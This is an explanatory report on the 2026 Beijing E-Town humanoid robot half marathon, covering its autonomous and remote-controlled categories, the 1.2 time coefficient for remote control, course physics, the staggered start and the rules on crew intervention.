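# Autonomy, remote control and race rules at the April 2026 Beijing humanoid robot half marathon

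## The Beijing robot half marathon and its two categories

The Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon is an annual road race for two-legged, human-shaped robots, held on the same day and route as a half marathon for people. The second edition took place on 19 April 2026 in Beijing E-Town (the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area), a technology district in the southeast of the city. More than 100 teams competed over the standard half-marathon distance of 21.0975 km, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The official winner, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, navigated autonomously and finished in 50:26, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The human world record was 57:20.

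The administrative committee of Beijing E-Town announced the race and explained its rules to the press. GMT8 Press' *2026 humanoid robot half marathon adds a new robot "Baturu" challenge race* (2026) lists the joint organisers as the Beijing city government, the state broadcaster, the Chinese Institute of Electronics and the World Robotics Cooperation Organization. By the registration deadline of 10 March, over 100 teams had applied with more than 300 robots of 26 brands, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). The 300 probably includes backup robots, which continue a race when a team's first robot cannot, so it is a poor guide to how many robots were running at any one time.

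Several teams entered Honor's running robot model, Shandian (闪电), which English-language reports translate as Lightning or Flash. Captions to Xinhua's race photographs identify one "Flash" from the Qitian Dasheng (Monkey King) team in the autonomous category and another from the Pofeng Shandian team in the remote-control category. Zhou (2026) reported in *Letter from China* that an operator in a golf cart trailed the first Honor robot across the line, and that the champion was a different Honor robot that navigated autonomously. The organisers ranked both categories together after multiplying the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2.

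### Balance and steering

A running robot has to keep its balance and navigate. Engineers treat these as separate problems, and Chinese coverage usually uses anatomical names for them. In *人形机器人挑战“半马” 冠军靠什么赢得比赛?* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV carried by Huanqiu, the "brain" makes high-level decisions and the "cerebellum" controls movement. The Chinese word for cerebellum means "small brain", and many English translations use that phrase.

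The gait controller, the onboard software that moves the joints, keeps the robot upright. In broad terms, it takes in a target speed and direction, reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body, calculates how each joint should move next, and repeats the cycle many times a second. CCTV put the 2025 course at about 250,000 precise joint movements for a two-legged robot, which is about 26 a second at that year's winning time of 2 hours and 40 minutes. Nobody can make those movements by hand, so the gait controller makes them whether the target speed and direction come from an operator with a joystick or from navigation software.

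Teams prepare the gait controller well before race day. Drawing on the makers' account, Pierce (2025) reported in *Robot Sets World Record as First Humanoid to Complete Half-Marathon* that the controller for Tiangong Ultra, the 2025 winner, was trained with a combination of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) and imitation learning (copying example movements). The makers added turns, slopes and rugged surfaces to the training as disturbances, so that the robot could adjust its gait in real time. This training helps a robot get through a bend without falling, but it doesn't determine whether the robot or a person decides to turn there.

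When a robot falls, spectators cannot easily tell whether its software or its handlers were at fault. In 2025, a G1 robot made by Unitree fell at the starting line. According to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), Unitree said a client had used the robot without Unitree's algorithms, which points to the control software. TechNode quoted the company as blaming mishandling by a third-party team, which points to the handlers.

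"Remote-controlled" describes only who picks the speed and direction. Navigation and gait are not fully separate, however. Zhao Wen, a control engineer for the Tiangong robots, told Zhou that by 2026 the "big brain" and "small brain" worked together to adjust the frequency and length of the robot's strides. A robot that senses a sharp corner ahead can shorten its steps before reaching it. This coordination affects how well the robot runs, but a robot with an excellent gait controller may still need a person to steer it.

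### The categories and the cases between them

In the **autonomous navigation category**, the robot chose its own path and speed without an operator steering it. Huanqiu's *从“能跑”到“自己跑”* (2026) divides the task into three parts that these robots completed independently: perceiving the surroundings, planning a path and deciding how to move. The robot must detect the edges of its lane and any obstacles in it, choose a clear path, and convert that path into a stream of speeds and directions for the gait controller.

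In the **remote-control category**, a human operator steered the robot during the race. Some reports call this "teleoperation" or "telecontrol". The two categories concern only steering. Separate rules covered physical help, such as lifting a fallen robot, and an autonomous robot still counted as autonomous after its crew picked it up.

Many real systems don't fit neatly into either description. An operator might hold a joystick for the whole distance, or give an occasional spoken command and leave the robot to carry it out. An engineer of Little Giant, a 75 cm robot that students entered in 2025, said on national television that it supported voice control. A robot can also follow a person, usually by means of a radio beacon. Lenovo's *UWB Following Services* describes a system in which a person wears a bracelet tag, and ultra-wideband radio (short pulses across a broad range of frequencies,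 good for measuring distance) gives the tag's two-dimensional position relative to a second device, the anchor. If the anchor is on the robot, this is the person's position relative to the robot, so software can steer towards the tag and speed up when it draws away.

A robot that follows a beacon does some of its own steering, working out the direction and distance to the pacer and correcting its course without anyone using a joystick. But the pacer chooses the path and the pace, including the line through each corner and the way around each obstacle. Autonomous navigation, as defined here, requires the robot to make those choices itself, so beacon-following does not qualify.

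The organisers' wording also tends to support this. In their 2025 notice, they classed "semi-autonomous" control as manual remote control. For 2026 they announced only two categories and applied the coefficient to teams that finished with "non-autonomous assistance" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). That phrase is broad enough to cover a human pacer as well as a joystick.

### The 2025 race

How a robot was controlled did not affect its ranking in the first edition, on 19 April 2025. The organisers accepted both manual and fully autonomous control and ranked teams by completion time plus a penalty for each change of robot, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), a guide to the rules published two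 days before the race, listed three permitted ways to run: autonomously, by following along, or under an engineer's remote control. The scoring gave teams no reason to attempt autonomous running, the hardest of the three.

Human operators with joysticks ran beside most of the robots, and some robots were on leashes, as Bloomberg reported. Small buses followed with engineers and substitute robots. One large robot with fans around its arms lost control and hit the barricade between the human and robot runners. Another, Huan Huan, collapsed shortly after the start and scattered its body armour over the track. Little Giant stopped briefly when smoke came out of its head. Its team had planned for it to cover only the first three miles.

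Sources differ slightly on the size of the field. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) lists 20 teams, while Bloomberg and Pierce report 21 robots. Most accounts report six finishers, and Bloomberg counted four of them within a four-hour limit.

Tiangong Ultra won in 2:40:42. The robot, about 1.8 m tall and 55 kg, came from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a government-backed research institute also known as X-Humanoid. It fell once and needed three battery changes, but its team did not need a substitute robot. Engineers accompanied it on foot, as photographs in Xinhua's *Beijing E-Town Half-Marathon and Humanoid Robots Half-Marathon* (2025) show.

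Later writers contradict one another on how Tiangong Ultra found its way. iRunFar (2026) calls it remote-controlled, while BriefGlance's *China's Robotics Leap* says it covered the distance "fully autonomously". The two more detailed accounts support neither label. Bloomberg's reporters described a man running ahead of the robot with a signalling device on his lower back, "for it to mimic his moves". According to Pierce, the makers contrasted the robot with typical humanoids, which people control by handset. They said it used ultra-wideband radio to track a target, calculated its own position, and adjusted its direction and speed by itself from start to finish.

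The two accounts are consistent if the device on the man's back was the target, which is by far the most likely reading. Tiangong Ultra followed a human pacer by radio beacon. "Mimic" is a little misleading, because this kind of beacon gives the pacer's position but not his leg movements, so the robot's gait was its own. It is unclear how much the robot's other sensors contributed. The makers said these sensors perceived the surroundings in real time and adapted the robot's speed and direction to the terrain, but they had a product to promote and did not distinguish the sensors' contribution from the beacon's. By the definitions above, the 2025 champion was a partial case and did not navigate autonomously.

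This matters because nearly every report of the 2026 race compares its winning time of 50:26 with the 2025 winner's 2:40:42. The gain in speed is real, but the two winners had solved different steering problems, and the 2025 method could not have produced the 2026 time. Tiangong Ultra averaged just under 8 km/h in 2025, a gentle jog for the man running in front of it. The 2026 winner averaged about 25 km/h, faster than any human has ever run a half marathon, so nobody on foot could have led it round the course or kept up beside it with a joystick.

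### What the organisers wanted to change

Beijing E-Town presented its plans for the second race at a press conference on 25 December 2025. *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (Yang, 2025) reports that Liang Liang, deputy director of the district's administrative committee, told reporters that "autonomy is no longer optional" and called it the core goal of the competition. Liang also wanted more robots to finish, with longer battery life and less reliance on operators, after several robots in the first race struggled to complete the course and some needed human assistance or a substitute. Liang thought heavier penalties for battery changes on the track and for replacement robots would force teams to build machines that could last the full distance.

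The measures aimed at steering were more specific. The organisers created the two categories and provisionally set the coefficient for remote-controlled robots at 1.2, according to *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (Sun, 2025), a report from the same press conference. They required remote operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out, and no longer allowed people to accompany robots on foot, which also ruled out a guide like the one who had run in front of Tiangong Ultra. Liang said the purpose was to help humanoid robots make the leap from "remote control" to "autonomy". The organisers also added a prize for the best perception to those for endurance, gait and design.

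The race also had a commercial motive. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the organisers promised the winning team industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan. After the race Liang, who Zhou reported held a post at the Chinese Institute of Electronics, said that robots "don't run just for the sake of running" and that the event was meant to pick out strong engineering teams and bring their technology closer to the market. A buyer who wants a robot for dangerous work in a remote place gains little from one that needs an attendant nearby with a joystick. Zhou asked how humanoid robots could get beyond their image as remote-controlled toys for enthusiasts.

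Even so, the organisers did not require autonomy. A team whose robot could not navigate by itself could still enter, run the same course, and win if the robot was fast enough to overcome the 20 percent time penalty.

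## The course, the separate lanes and the start

Remote-controlled and autonomous robots followed the same course. It began on Kechuang 17th Street, beside Tongming Lake, and ended in Nanhaizi Park, passing Robot World, Pawlonia Boulevard and the headquarters of the display maker BOE, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Sun described the course as a mix of main urban roads, a stretch that hosts international car races, and parkland. The park section was new in 2026, according to a Guangming Daily report carried by Huanqiu. It changed conditions for the robots' legs and sensors. Trees can weaken satellite signals, and foliage gives a laser scanner fewer flat surfaces to measure than buildings do.

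Most teams knew the route before race day. On the night of 11 April, more than 70 teams from both categories ran the full distance under race rules, on main roads and through parkland (Beijing Municipal Government, *Race to Start This Weekend!*, 2026). The organisers had also promised to help each team map the course (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025).

### Surfaces and slopes

Reports of the race often mention "more than ten types of terrain". The official examples are flat roads, slopes, curves and narrow sections, so the count includes the shape of the road as well as its material. Huanqiu adds manhole covers and alternating hard and soft surfaces.

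A change of surface matters because a running robot lands on one foot several times a second, and its gait controller has to predict how the ground will push back. On soft ground the foot sinks slightly and the push comes late, while on a steel manhole cover the foot may slip. The controller has to correct the error within the next step or two. But an operator who sees a cover in time can guide the robot around it.

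The slopes reached 8 percent, and the total climb was 100 m, according to Zhou. A gradient of 8 percent means that the road rises 8 m for every 100 m travelled horizontally, an angle of about 4.6 degrees. The power needed to lift each kilogram of the robot up such a slope is the strength of gravity times the speed times the sine of the angle. The winner covered 21,097.5 m in 3,026 seconds, an average of 6.97 m/s, so at that speed:

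power per kilogram = 9.81 × 6.97 × 0.080 ≈ 5.5 watts

For a 60 kg robot, this comes to about 330 watts on top of what it uses to run on flat ground. If the leg motors can't deliver the extra power or the cooling system can't remove the extra heat, the robot has to slow down.

The hills tested the robots' peak power and balance more than their battery capacity. Lifting 60 kg through the total climb of 100 m takes about 16 watt-hours, roughly the capacity of a phone battery, although motor losses raise the real figure. The steepest slope was 8 percent, which would gain the full 100 m in about 1.25 km, so climbs that steep can have made up at most 6 percent of the course.

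Balance is harder on a slope because the ground is higher or lower than a flat-ground gait is designed for. If a robot takes 1.5 m steps (an assumed figure), its first foothold on an 8 percent slope is up to 12 cm higher or lower than on level road. On the way down, the legs also have to absorb energy at about the rate they supplied it on the way up, or the robot speeds up.

### Turns, narrow passages and the traffic island

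Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein counted about 20 turns, and Zhou counted 22. These figures are compatible because "about 20" may be rounded and any count depends on which gentle bends are included. Several turns were close to right angles. Twenty-two turns average one every 960 m, or every 2 minutes and 17 seconds at the winner's average speed.

To follow a bend, a runner has to accelerate sideways, towards the centre of the curve. The acceleration needed is the square of the speed divided by the radius. The radii of the bends are not public, but for an assumed radius of 10 m and the winner's average speed:

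sideways acceleration = 6.97² ÷ 10 ≈ 4.9 m/s²

That is about half the acceleration due to gravity. The robot would have to lean inwards by about 26 degrees, and its soles would need a sideways grip equal to half its weight. Rubber on dry asphalt can usually provide this, but dust, water or a manhole cover in the bend might reduce the grip too far, so a robot has to slow down unless it can rely on its footing.

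Slowing down helps a lot because the sideways acceleration needed grows with the square of the speed. At 5 m/s the same bend needs only 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of gravity. Unitree's H1 had reached a peak of 10 m/s in testing, according to Beijing Municipal Government. At that speed a 10 m bend would require a sideways force slightly greater than the robot's weight, which is probably more than the grip of its soles could provide.

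A robot loses little time by slowing for turns. If it braked from 7 to 5 m/s, ran through a right-angle bend of 10 m radius and accelerated back to 7 m/s, changing speed at a gentle 1 m/s² both times, it would lose about a second and a half. Even if all 22 turns were that sharp, it would lose about half a minute in total, or 1 percent of the winning time. It loses far more time if it falls. In a preview that Huanqiu carried, the state broadcaster CCTV said that sharp turns at speed require posture corrections within milliseconds, because a robot falls if its centre of gravity shifts too far.

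The turn also has to begin at the right moment. Braking from 7 to 5 m/s at that rate takes 12 m, so the robot or its operator must anticipate the bend at least that far ahead. A map makes this easier because it shows where every corner is. Zhao Mingguo, an automation researcher at Tsinghua University, told Zhou that navigating such a track autonomously was a major test of a robot's agility.

The organisers also stationed a humanoid robot in a fluorescent green police uniform at a turn. Huanqiu's reporters saw it stand in a marked area, gesture to the competitors to turn left and give spoken instructions. Autonomous robots with a map of the course did not need these signals, nor did remote-controlled robots, whose operators knew the way.

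In the narrow passages, robots had less room to correct steering errors. In the Guangming Daily report that Huanqiu carried, Li Xiang, chairman of a company involved in cleaning the course, said that large road sweepers could not easily enter some sections and might scrape the guardrails. Such vehicles are typically about 2.5 m wide, so the tightest passages were probably not much wider than 3 m. A robot half a metre wide in the middle of a 3 m passage has 1.25 m of clearance on each side. If it runs at 7 m/s and heads 5 degrees off course, it drifts sideways by 0.6 m every second and touches the barrier after about two seconds.

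Zhou wrote that the turns required centimetre-level precision. By this arithmetic, however, a robot could avoid the barriers even with errors of 10 or 20 cm, if it corrected them quickly. Greater precision would still help it take the shortest line through a bend.

Robots had to choose which side of the traffic island to pass as well as steer accurately. To move 1.5 m sideways, a robot accelerating towards its new line at a modest 2 m/s² and then slowing its sideways movement at the same rate needs about 1.7 seconds. At the winner's average speed, it covers 12 m in that time. A robot that first detected the island 5 m ahead would have to swerve much harder or brake. Speed made each of these obstacles more difficult. Zhou reported that one Honor robot's momentum carried it into a safety barrier before it could stop.

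### Separate lanes for robots and people

About 12,000 people ran the human half marathon on the same morning. Beijing Municipal Government's *Wanna Run with Robots?* (2026) says that people and robots would start at the same time and share a course, with barriers or green belts between them. Xinhua's *Beijing E-Town humanoid robot half-marathon set for April 2026* (2025) describes the layout more clearly, as separate tracks divided by guardrail fences or median strips. On a road with a planted median, the organisers could put people on one side and robots on the other.

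According to Xinhua, the stated reason for the separation was safety. A 60 kg robot moving at the winning robot's average speed has as much kinetic energy as if it had fallen about 2.5 m, and much of its body is metal. The winning robot was also faster than anyone in the human race, where the men's winner took 1:07:47. Without a barrier, the leading robots would have had to weave through the runners at about 25 km/h.

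Because of the barriers, the robots did not have to predict what people would do, which is one of the hardest parts of navigating a city street. On an open street, a robot has to estimate whether the person ahead will step aside, stop or cross in front of it. It also has to deal with cars, cyclists and junctions, and know when to give way. Xinhua's photographs show runners close to autonomous Booster T2 and Unitree H1 robots, so people were often within sensor range, but a robot that had correctly located the barrier could ignore anyone beyond it when planning its path.

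A barrier also helps a robot navigate. A laser scanner can easily detect a continuous fence, and a robot that keeps a steady distance from it will stay roughly on course even if it estimates its position along the road poorly. This is less reliable where the fence has gaps or changes to greenery. A robot can also fall if it drifts into the barrier.

Each robot shared the lane with other robots, some of them slow or fallen, and with crews who stopped to change batteries. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot, and remote operators also rode in vehicles. During the night rehearsal, Unitree's H1 briefly outran the electric vehicle supporting it. Yao Bin, an engineer at Honor, recalled in the Guangming Daily report on Huanqiu that in one race a robot had hit the lead car, recovered its balance and returned to the course. A robot in a closed lane therefore still had to detect moving objects,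 but there were fewer kinds of them, and most travelled in the same direction.

### The staggered start and overtaking

The starting gun went off at 7:30 for both people and robots, but the organisers released the robots one at a time, every 30 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government. Tencent Technology, the technology news desk of the Chinese internet company Tencent, described two columns with one-minute intervals. The columns may have alternated, with the second column's robots leaving 30 seconds after the first's, which would fit both accounts. The robots could also have left in pairs, one from each column. Either way, two robots left per minute.

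The staggered start kept the robots from tangling in the first few metres. In 2025 some robots fell at or soon after the start, and in a packed group one fall can bring down several others. With a 30-second interval, a robot running at 7 m/s is 210 m ahead when the next one starts.

That gap lasts only if the second robot is no faster than the first, and speeds varied widely. The robots' time limit was 3 hours and 40 minutes, according to Xinhua, which a robot could meet by averaging under 6 km/h, a brisk walk. The winner averaged more than four times that speed. A Tiangong Ultra that finished in about 1 hour and 15 minutes, a good time for this field, averaged 4.7 m/s. A robot with the winner's average speed could start up to 24 minutes later than one like this, as many as 49 places behind it in the starting order, and still overtake it.

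Overtaking was therefore a normal part of the race, and the rules required robots to pass on the left and keep a gap of more than 5 m. The robot or its operator had to recognise a slower machine ahead, check that the left side was clear, move across and stay there until safely past. A fixed passing side makes this easier, because the robot in front can hold its line and the one behind does not have to choose a side. In a passage 3 m wide there might be no room to pass, particularly with golf carts in the lane, and the faster robot would have to wait.

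At the winner's average speed, a robot covers the 5 m minimum gap in about 0.7 seconds. If the robot ahead fell and stopped immediately, the follower would have to brake at half the acceleration of gravity to stop within that distance, even if it reacted instantly. Few runners, human or robot, can do that without falling. The gap was adequate for slow robots and for robots moving at similar speeds, but a fast robot needed either more space or the ability to swerve.

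The staggered release also made the race hard to follow from the roadside. The organising committee counted 102 teams. If each team started one robot, at 30-second intervals, the last robot left 50 minutes and 30 seconds after the first. That is almost exactly the winner's net time, so a robot of that speed starting first would have been finishing as the last one started. If the time limit had run from each robot's own start, the last robot could have stayed on the course until about noon, after the event's scheduled end at 10:40.

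A robot's time of arrival depended on its place in the starting order as well as its speed. With one release every 30 seconds, the robot in starting position *n* crossed the finish line at:

arrival after the first start = 30 × (*n* − 1) seconds + net time

If the first robot to start took 60 minutes and the forty-first, which left 20 minutes later, took 50, the forty-first would cross the finish line ten minutes after the first despite running the course ten minutes faster. Timing chips recorded when each robot crossed the start and finish lines, so the organisers could correct the results for the different starting times.

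Zhou described the Tiangong Ultra swerving past its nearest rival in an S-shaped curve over the last 50 m and finishing narrowly ahead. But unless the two robots had started together, the one that crossed the line later could still have had the better time.

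## How finishing times were scored

The organisers did not rank the teams by running time alone. A remote-controlled Lightning ran the shortest time of the day and came fourth.

### Chips, mats and judges

The timing system used RFID chips, small tags that transmit an identification number by radio when a reader is near. The Beijing Municipal Government lists pressure-sensitive mats at the start, the checkpoints, the aid stations, the finish and the "exit points", which were probably where robots that had dropped out could leave the course. Presumably the mat registered a footfall and the chip identified the robot. A robot's net time is its finish time minus its start time, so it includes any minutes spent lying on the road or waiting for a battery.

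The mats between the start and finish guarded against shortcuts, because a robot that skipped part of the course would be missing a checkpoint reading. Timing alone would have needed only the mats at the start and finish.

A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and logged rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times as they happened, because the timing mats could not detect these. With 102 teams, the organisers needed about a hundred judges, unless some followed two robots in turn. The judges may not all have applied the rules in the same way, so the penalties were probably less consistent than the chip times.

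The equipment could not show who was steering either. The coefficient depended on the category a team entered and, presumably, on the judge noticing if someone in an autonomous team's vehicle picked up a controller.

### The formula

At the press conference in December 2025, the organisers announced how they would combine these measurements. In Sun's account, an autonomous team's result was its net time plus its time penalties, and a remote-controlled team's was its net time multiplied by 1.2, plus its time penalties. Both follow one formula:

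result = coefficient × net time + time penalties

The coefficient was 1.0 for autonomous robots and, provisionally, 1.2 for remote-controlled ones. The final rulebook does not appear to be public, but race-day accounts agree that the organisers kept the 1.2. Huanqiu reporter Li Wenyao (2026) wrote that remote-controlled teams had to multiply their net time by 1.2, and Huanqiu gave the coefficients as 1.0 and 1.2. The Beijing Municipal Government gave the example of a remote-controlled robot that finished in 60 minutes and received a result of 72 minutes. None of these sources mentions a change in how the organisers added penalties, so the December formula very probably applied in full.

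The coefficient multiplied only the net time, so a given penalty added the same number of minutes to the result in both categories. If a remote-controlled robot ran for 60 minutes and its team received a five-minute penalty (an invented figure), its result was 72 + 5 = 77 minutes. Adding the penalty before multiplying would have given 78 minutes.

This small difference slightly changed the tactics. Each minute on the road added 72 seconds to a remote-controlled team's ranked time, while each minute of penalty added only 60. If a fresh battery saved a robot exactly as much time on the road as the penalty for changing it, an autonomous team would gain nothing from the change, but a remote-controlled team would improve its ranked time by a fifth of the penalty.

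### How 48:19 became fourth place

The fastest net time of the race was 48:19, or 2,899 seconds, by a Lightning with a human operator. With no penalties, its result was:

1.2 × 2,899 = 3,478.8 seconds ≈ 57:59

Three autonomous robots had better results: 50:26, 50:56 and 53:01. AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) took the official winning time of 50:26 from a WeChat post by Beijing E-Town. The remote-controlled robot covered the course 2 minutes and 7 seconds faster than the winner, but the coefficient added 9 minutes and 40 seconds to its time, which put it 7 minutes and 33 seconds behind.

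To win, it would have needed a net time under 42:02 (3,026 ÷ 1.2 = 2,521.7 seconds). That would have required an average speed of about 8.4 m/s, 15 percent faster than it ran. Even third place would have required a time of 44:10.

A much smaller coefficient would also have given the race an autonomous winner. Dividing each rival's time by 2,899 seconds gives the coefficient at which the two robots would have tied, which is about 1.044 for the winner, 1.054 for the runner-up and 1.097 for the third-place robot.

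| Coefficient | Result of the remote-controlled Lightning | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 48:19 | 1st |
| 1.05 | 50:44 | 2nd |
| 1.07 | 51:42 | 3rd |
| 1.10 | 53:09 | 4th |
| 1.20 | 57:59 | 4th |

The weighting decided who won, but any coefficient above about 1.044 would have produced the same champion, and any from 1.10 to 1.20 the same top four. This assumes the same running times. With a coefficient of 1.05, teams might have prepared differently, and Honor might have put more of its effort into the remote-controlled robots.

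### When autonomy paid

Consider a team that could enter the same robot in either category and expected the same penalties in both. Autonomy gave it the better result if:

autonomous net time < 1.2 × remote-controlled net time

A robot that steered itself could therefore take up to 20 percent longer, at an average speed about 17 percent lower, and still score no worse than it would have with an operator. A robot that needed 60 minutes with an operator could take almost 72 on its own. The extra time had to cover everything the navigation software did worse than a person, such as braking too early for bends or stopping when it lost track of its position.

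The allowance looks generous for the best robots. The fastest autonomous Lightning took 4.4 percent longer than the fastest remote-controlled one. That gap is only a rough measure of how much self-steering slows a robot, because the two were separate machines from separate teams, and one may have been better tuned or luckier. But if self-steering slowed the robot by anywhere near 4 percent, the coefficient compensated for it several times over.

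The time penalty for remote control was proportional to the time on the course, adding 12 minutes to a one-hour run and 30 minutes to a run of two and a half hours. Every remote-controlled robot's time therefore rose by the same percentage. A fixed penalty of 10 minutes would have added about 20 percent to the winner's time but only 5 percent to a time of 3 hours and 20 minutes, so slow teams would have had little reason to give up remote control.

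It is harder to say whether the slower teams found the offer equally attractive. A robot at walking pace has more time to detect an obstacle and correct its course, so self-steering probably slows it by a smaller percentage than it slows a fast robot. But a team whose robot can barely run may not have working navigation software, in which case it could not have used the better coefficient.

The coefficient also compensated autonomous robots only for slowness, so it did not help one that got lost and never recorded a finishing time. A team that mainly wanted to finish could therefore sensibly choose an operator, even if it expected autonomy to give a better result on a good day. A team with no hope of a high place also lost little by accepting the time penalty, since the organisers reserved the large industrial order for the winner.

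### Whether the surcharge changed teams' choices

Zhou wrote that close to 40 percent of the robots attempted the race on their own "as a result" of the rule, which implies that some teams chose autonomy to avoid the time penalty.

The timing is consistent with the coefficient having encouraged teams to enter autonomous robots. In 2025, when the ranking ignored the method of control, the share of autonomous teams was almost negligible, according to organisers' data in Huanqiu. The organisers announced the coefficient on 25 December 2025. When registration closed 75 days later, autonomous teams made up 38 percent of the field, according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

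But other things changed over the same period. The field grew nearly fivefold and the number of universities tenfold, so most of the 2026 teams were newcomers rather than returning teams that had switched. The organisers offered to help teams map the course, and Yang reported that they planned two training camps for January and February. Navigation software was also improving. Seventy-five days is little time to build a navigation system from scratch, so some of these teams had probably started before they heard of the coefficient. No team in Zhou's report names the surcharge as its reason.

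The rule probably persuaded some teams to choose self-steering, mainly those that already had usable navigation software but were unsure whether to trust it for 21 km. About 60 percent of teams still registered for remote control, although they knew it would add a fifth to their time. For them, self-steering must have been impossible, too risky or more than a fifth slower, or else the ranking mattered little.

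### Why 1.2

The Beijing Municipal Government said the weighting was meant to encourage autonomy. That explains why there was a coefficient, but the organisers do not seem to have said publicly why they chose 1.2 rather than, say, 1.1 or 1.5.

The World Humanoid Robot Games, a multi-sport event for robots first held in 2025, had used a weighting of about the same size. The organising committee's rules, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025), multiplied a fully autonomous robot's time by 0.8 and left a remote-controlled robot's time unchanged. This applied to the 100 m, 400 m and 1,500 m races, the 4 × 100 m relay and the 100 m obstacle race. Teams had to declare their method of control before the race and could not change it afterwards, and the operator of an autonomous robot could give it only the command to start. As at the half marathon, semi-autonomous control counted as remote control.

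A 20 percent discount for autonomous robots favours them slightly more than a 20 percent surcharge on remote-controlled ones, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. To match a remote-controlled robot that takes 60 minutes, an autonomous one can take up to 75 minutes under the Games' rule and up to 72 under the half marathon's. With the Games' weighting, the remote-controlled Lightning would have needed about 40:20 to win in Beijing E-Town, instead of 42:01. The half marathon's organisers may have borrowed the 20 percent figure from the Games and turned the discount into a surcharge, but this is only a guess.

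The surcharge makes comparison with human runners simpler because an autonomous robot without penalties keeps its real time as its official result. Under the Games' rule, the champion's official result would have been 40:21 instead of its real time, and the organisers would have had to explain both numbers when comparing it with the human record.

### Other rules in 2026 and the 2027 race

The Games soon dropped this weighting. In April 2026 the organisers made the 100 m fully autonomous, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2026). In June, Xinhua reported that they had done the same for the 400 m, the 1,500 m and the relay, citing rapid progress in autonomous running. By the August event, the only track events that still allowed remote control were the 100 m and 400 m obstacle races, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), which calls them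 hurdle races. Registrations for the Games as a whole still rose from 280 teams to 666 under the stricter rules, although the number of events also nearly doubled.

In the obstacle races, however, the organisers allowed both methods of control and abolished the coefficient, because they wanted to focus on whether robots could get through difficult terrain reliably. Every robot in the 400 m obstacle final on 24 August ran under remote control, according to CCTV News' *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026).

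This does not prove that teams go back to operators as soon as autonomy no longer gives them a scoring advantage. The 400 m obstacle race was new, so there was no earlier final with a coefficient to compare it with. It was also a much harder test of perception than a road, with 16 obstacles, including a crawling tunnel and a platform that robots had to climb.

In Beijing Daily's *全尺寸机器人将迎障碍赛复杂场景大考* (2026), Dai Boyang, who led the team of the robot maker PNDbotics, said that its robot, Adam, had mostly walked "blind" in 2025, without knowing which obstacle was in front of it. For 2026 the team trained movement models for the various obstacles and had an operator switch between them by remote control. Dai hoped that Adam would one day recognise an obstacle and choose the right model itself. A team in that position would probably have needed an operator whatever the coefficient was, unless its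 robot went back to walking blind.

Beijing E-Town's own Robot Warrior Challenge, an obstacle contest based on disaster rescue, avoids having to convert results between control methods. The organisers planned six categories for its October 2026 edition, one for each combination of two control methods and three types of robot (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Beijing to host robotics competition in October*). But a remote-controlled team can then win its category without competing against an autonomous one, so the format puts less pressure on it to switch to autonomous control.

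The third half marathon will take place on 18 April 2027. The organisers opened pre-registration in August 2026 and said they would publish the competition rules through the race's WeChat account, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). They promised a better competition format, as Beijing Daily reported, and a larger stage with richer rewards, according to IT Home's *2027 北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松大赛开启全球邀请，赛事规格再升级* (2026). They did not mention a new coefficient or a ban on remote control in these announcements. If they followed the Games and required autonomy, more than half the teams in a field like that of 2026 would have to manage without their operators or drop out.

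## What human help the rules allowed

Autonomous robots still had crews, who could change a robot's battery, replace the robot with another or lift it off the road. But the organisers restricted who could accompany a robot and when they could touch it.

### Crews and operators

Each team could send at most three members with its robot, and they had to ride because following on foot was banned. Remote operators could leave their vehicles only when necessary, according to Sun, or when "absolutely necessary", according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Neither account defines "necessary".

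Some operators may not have been on the course. Machine Herald's *Beijing's Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Returns With Over 300 Machines* (2026), an AI-written summary of a South China Morning Post report, describes them as working from a following vehicle or a control centre, but the official announcements mention only vehicles.

Three people is a small crew for a robot of this size. Unitree's H1 weighs 47 to 62 kg, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, so two adults can lift it, though not comfortably. A remote operator probably counted towards the three, which would have left two people to handle batteries and falls unless the operator put down the controller. An autonomous team had all three available. It is unclear whether the vehicle's driver also counted.

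The ban on followers also meant that in 2026 a crew could usually help a robot only after it had fallen. In 2025 a handler running beside a robot or holding its leash had a chance of steadying it when it stumbled. A passenger in a vehicle several metres behind has no time to climb out and catch it. An object dropped from hip height, about 0.9 m, hits the ground in 0.43 seconds, and a toppling robot takes somewhat longer.

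A fast robot might also be well ahead of its crew when it fell, because golf carts typically reach 20 to 25 km/h and the winner averaged about 25. A crew 100 m behind in a cart doing 20 km/h would need 18 seconds to reach the robot, which counted towards the robot's net time.

### When people could touch an autonomous robot

Li (2026) reported that people could intervene in the autonomous group in only four situations, but did not list them. Tencent Technology named three: changing a battery, switching to a backup robot and dealing with a fall. A referee had to confirm each situation first. Machine Herald listed the same three, although its wording may mean that only falls needed official approval.

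Neither the fourth situation nor the full rulebook is public. The organisers may have counted battery changes at a supply station separately from emergency changes elsewhere, since the two carried different penalties. That would explain why Tencent Technology lists three situations and Li four, but there is no direct evidence for it. The fourth could also be emergency repair. In 2025 the organisers sent support vehicles along the route to help with repairs and replacements, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, and stocked the aid stations with technical tools as well as batteries.

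If repair was on the list, a team whose robot had a loose foot or an overheating motor could stop and fix the fault. Otherwise, the team had to let the robot carry on as it was, use a backup or withdraw, unless the referee allowed the repair during a battery change.

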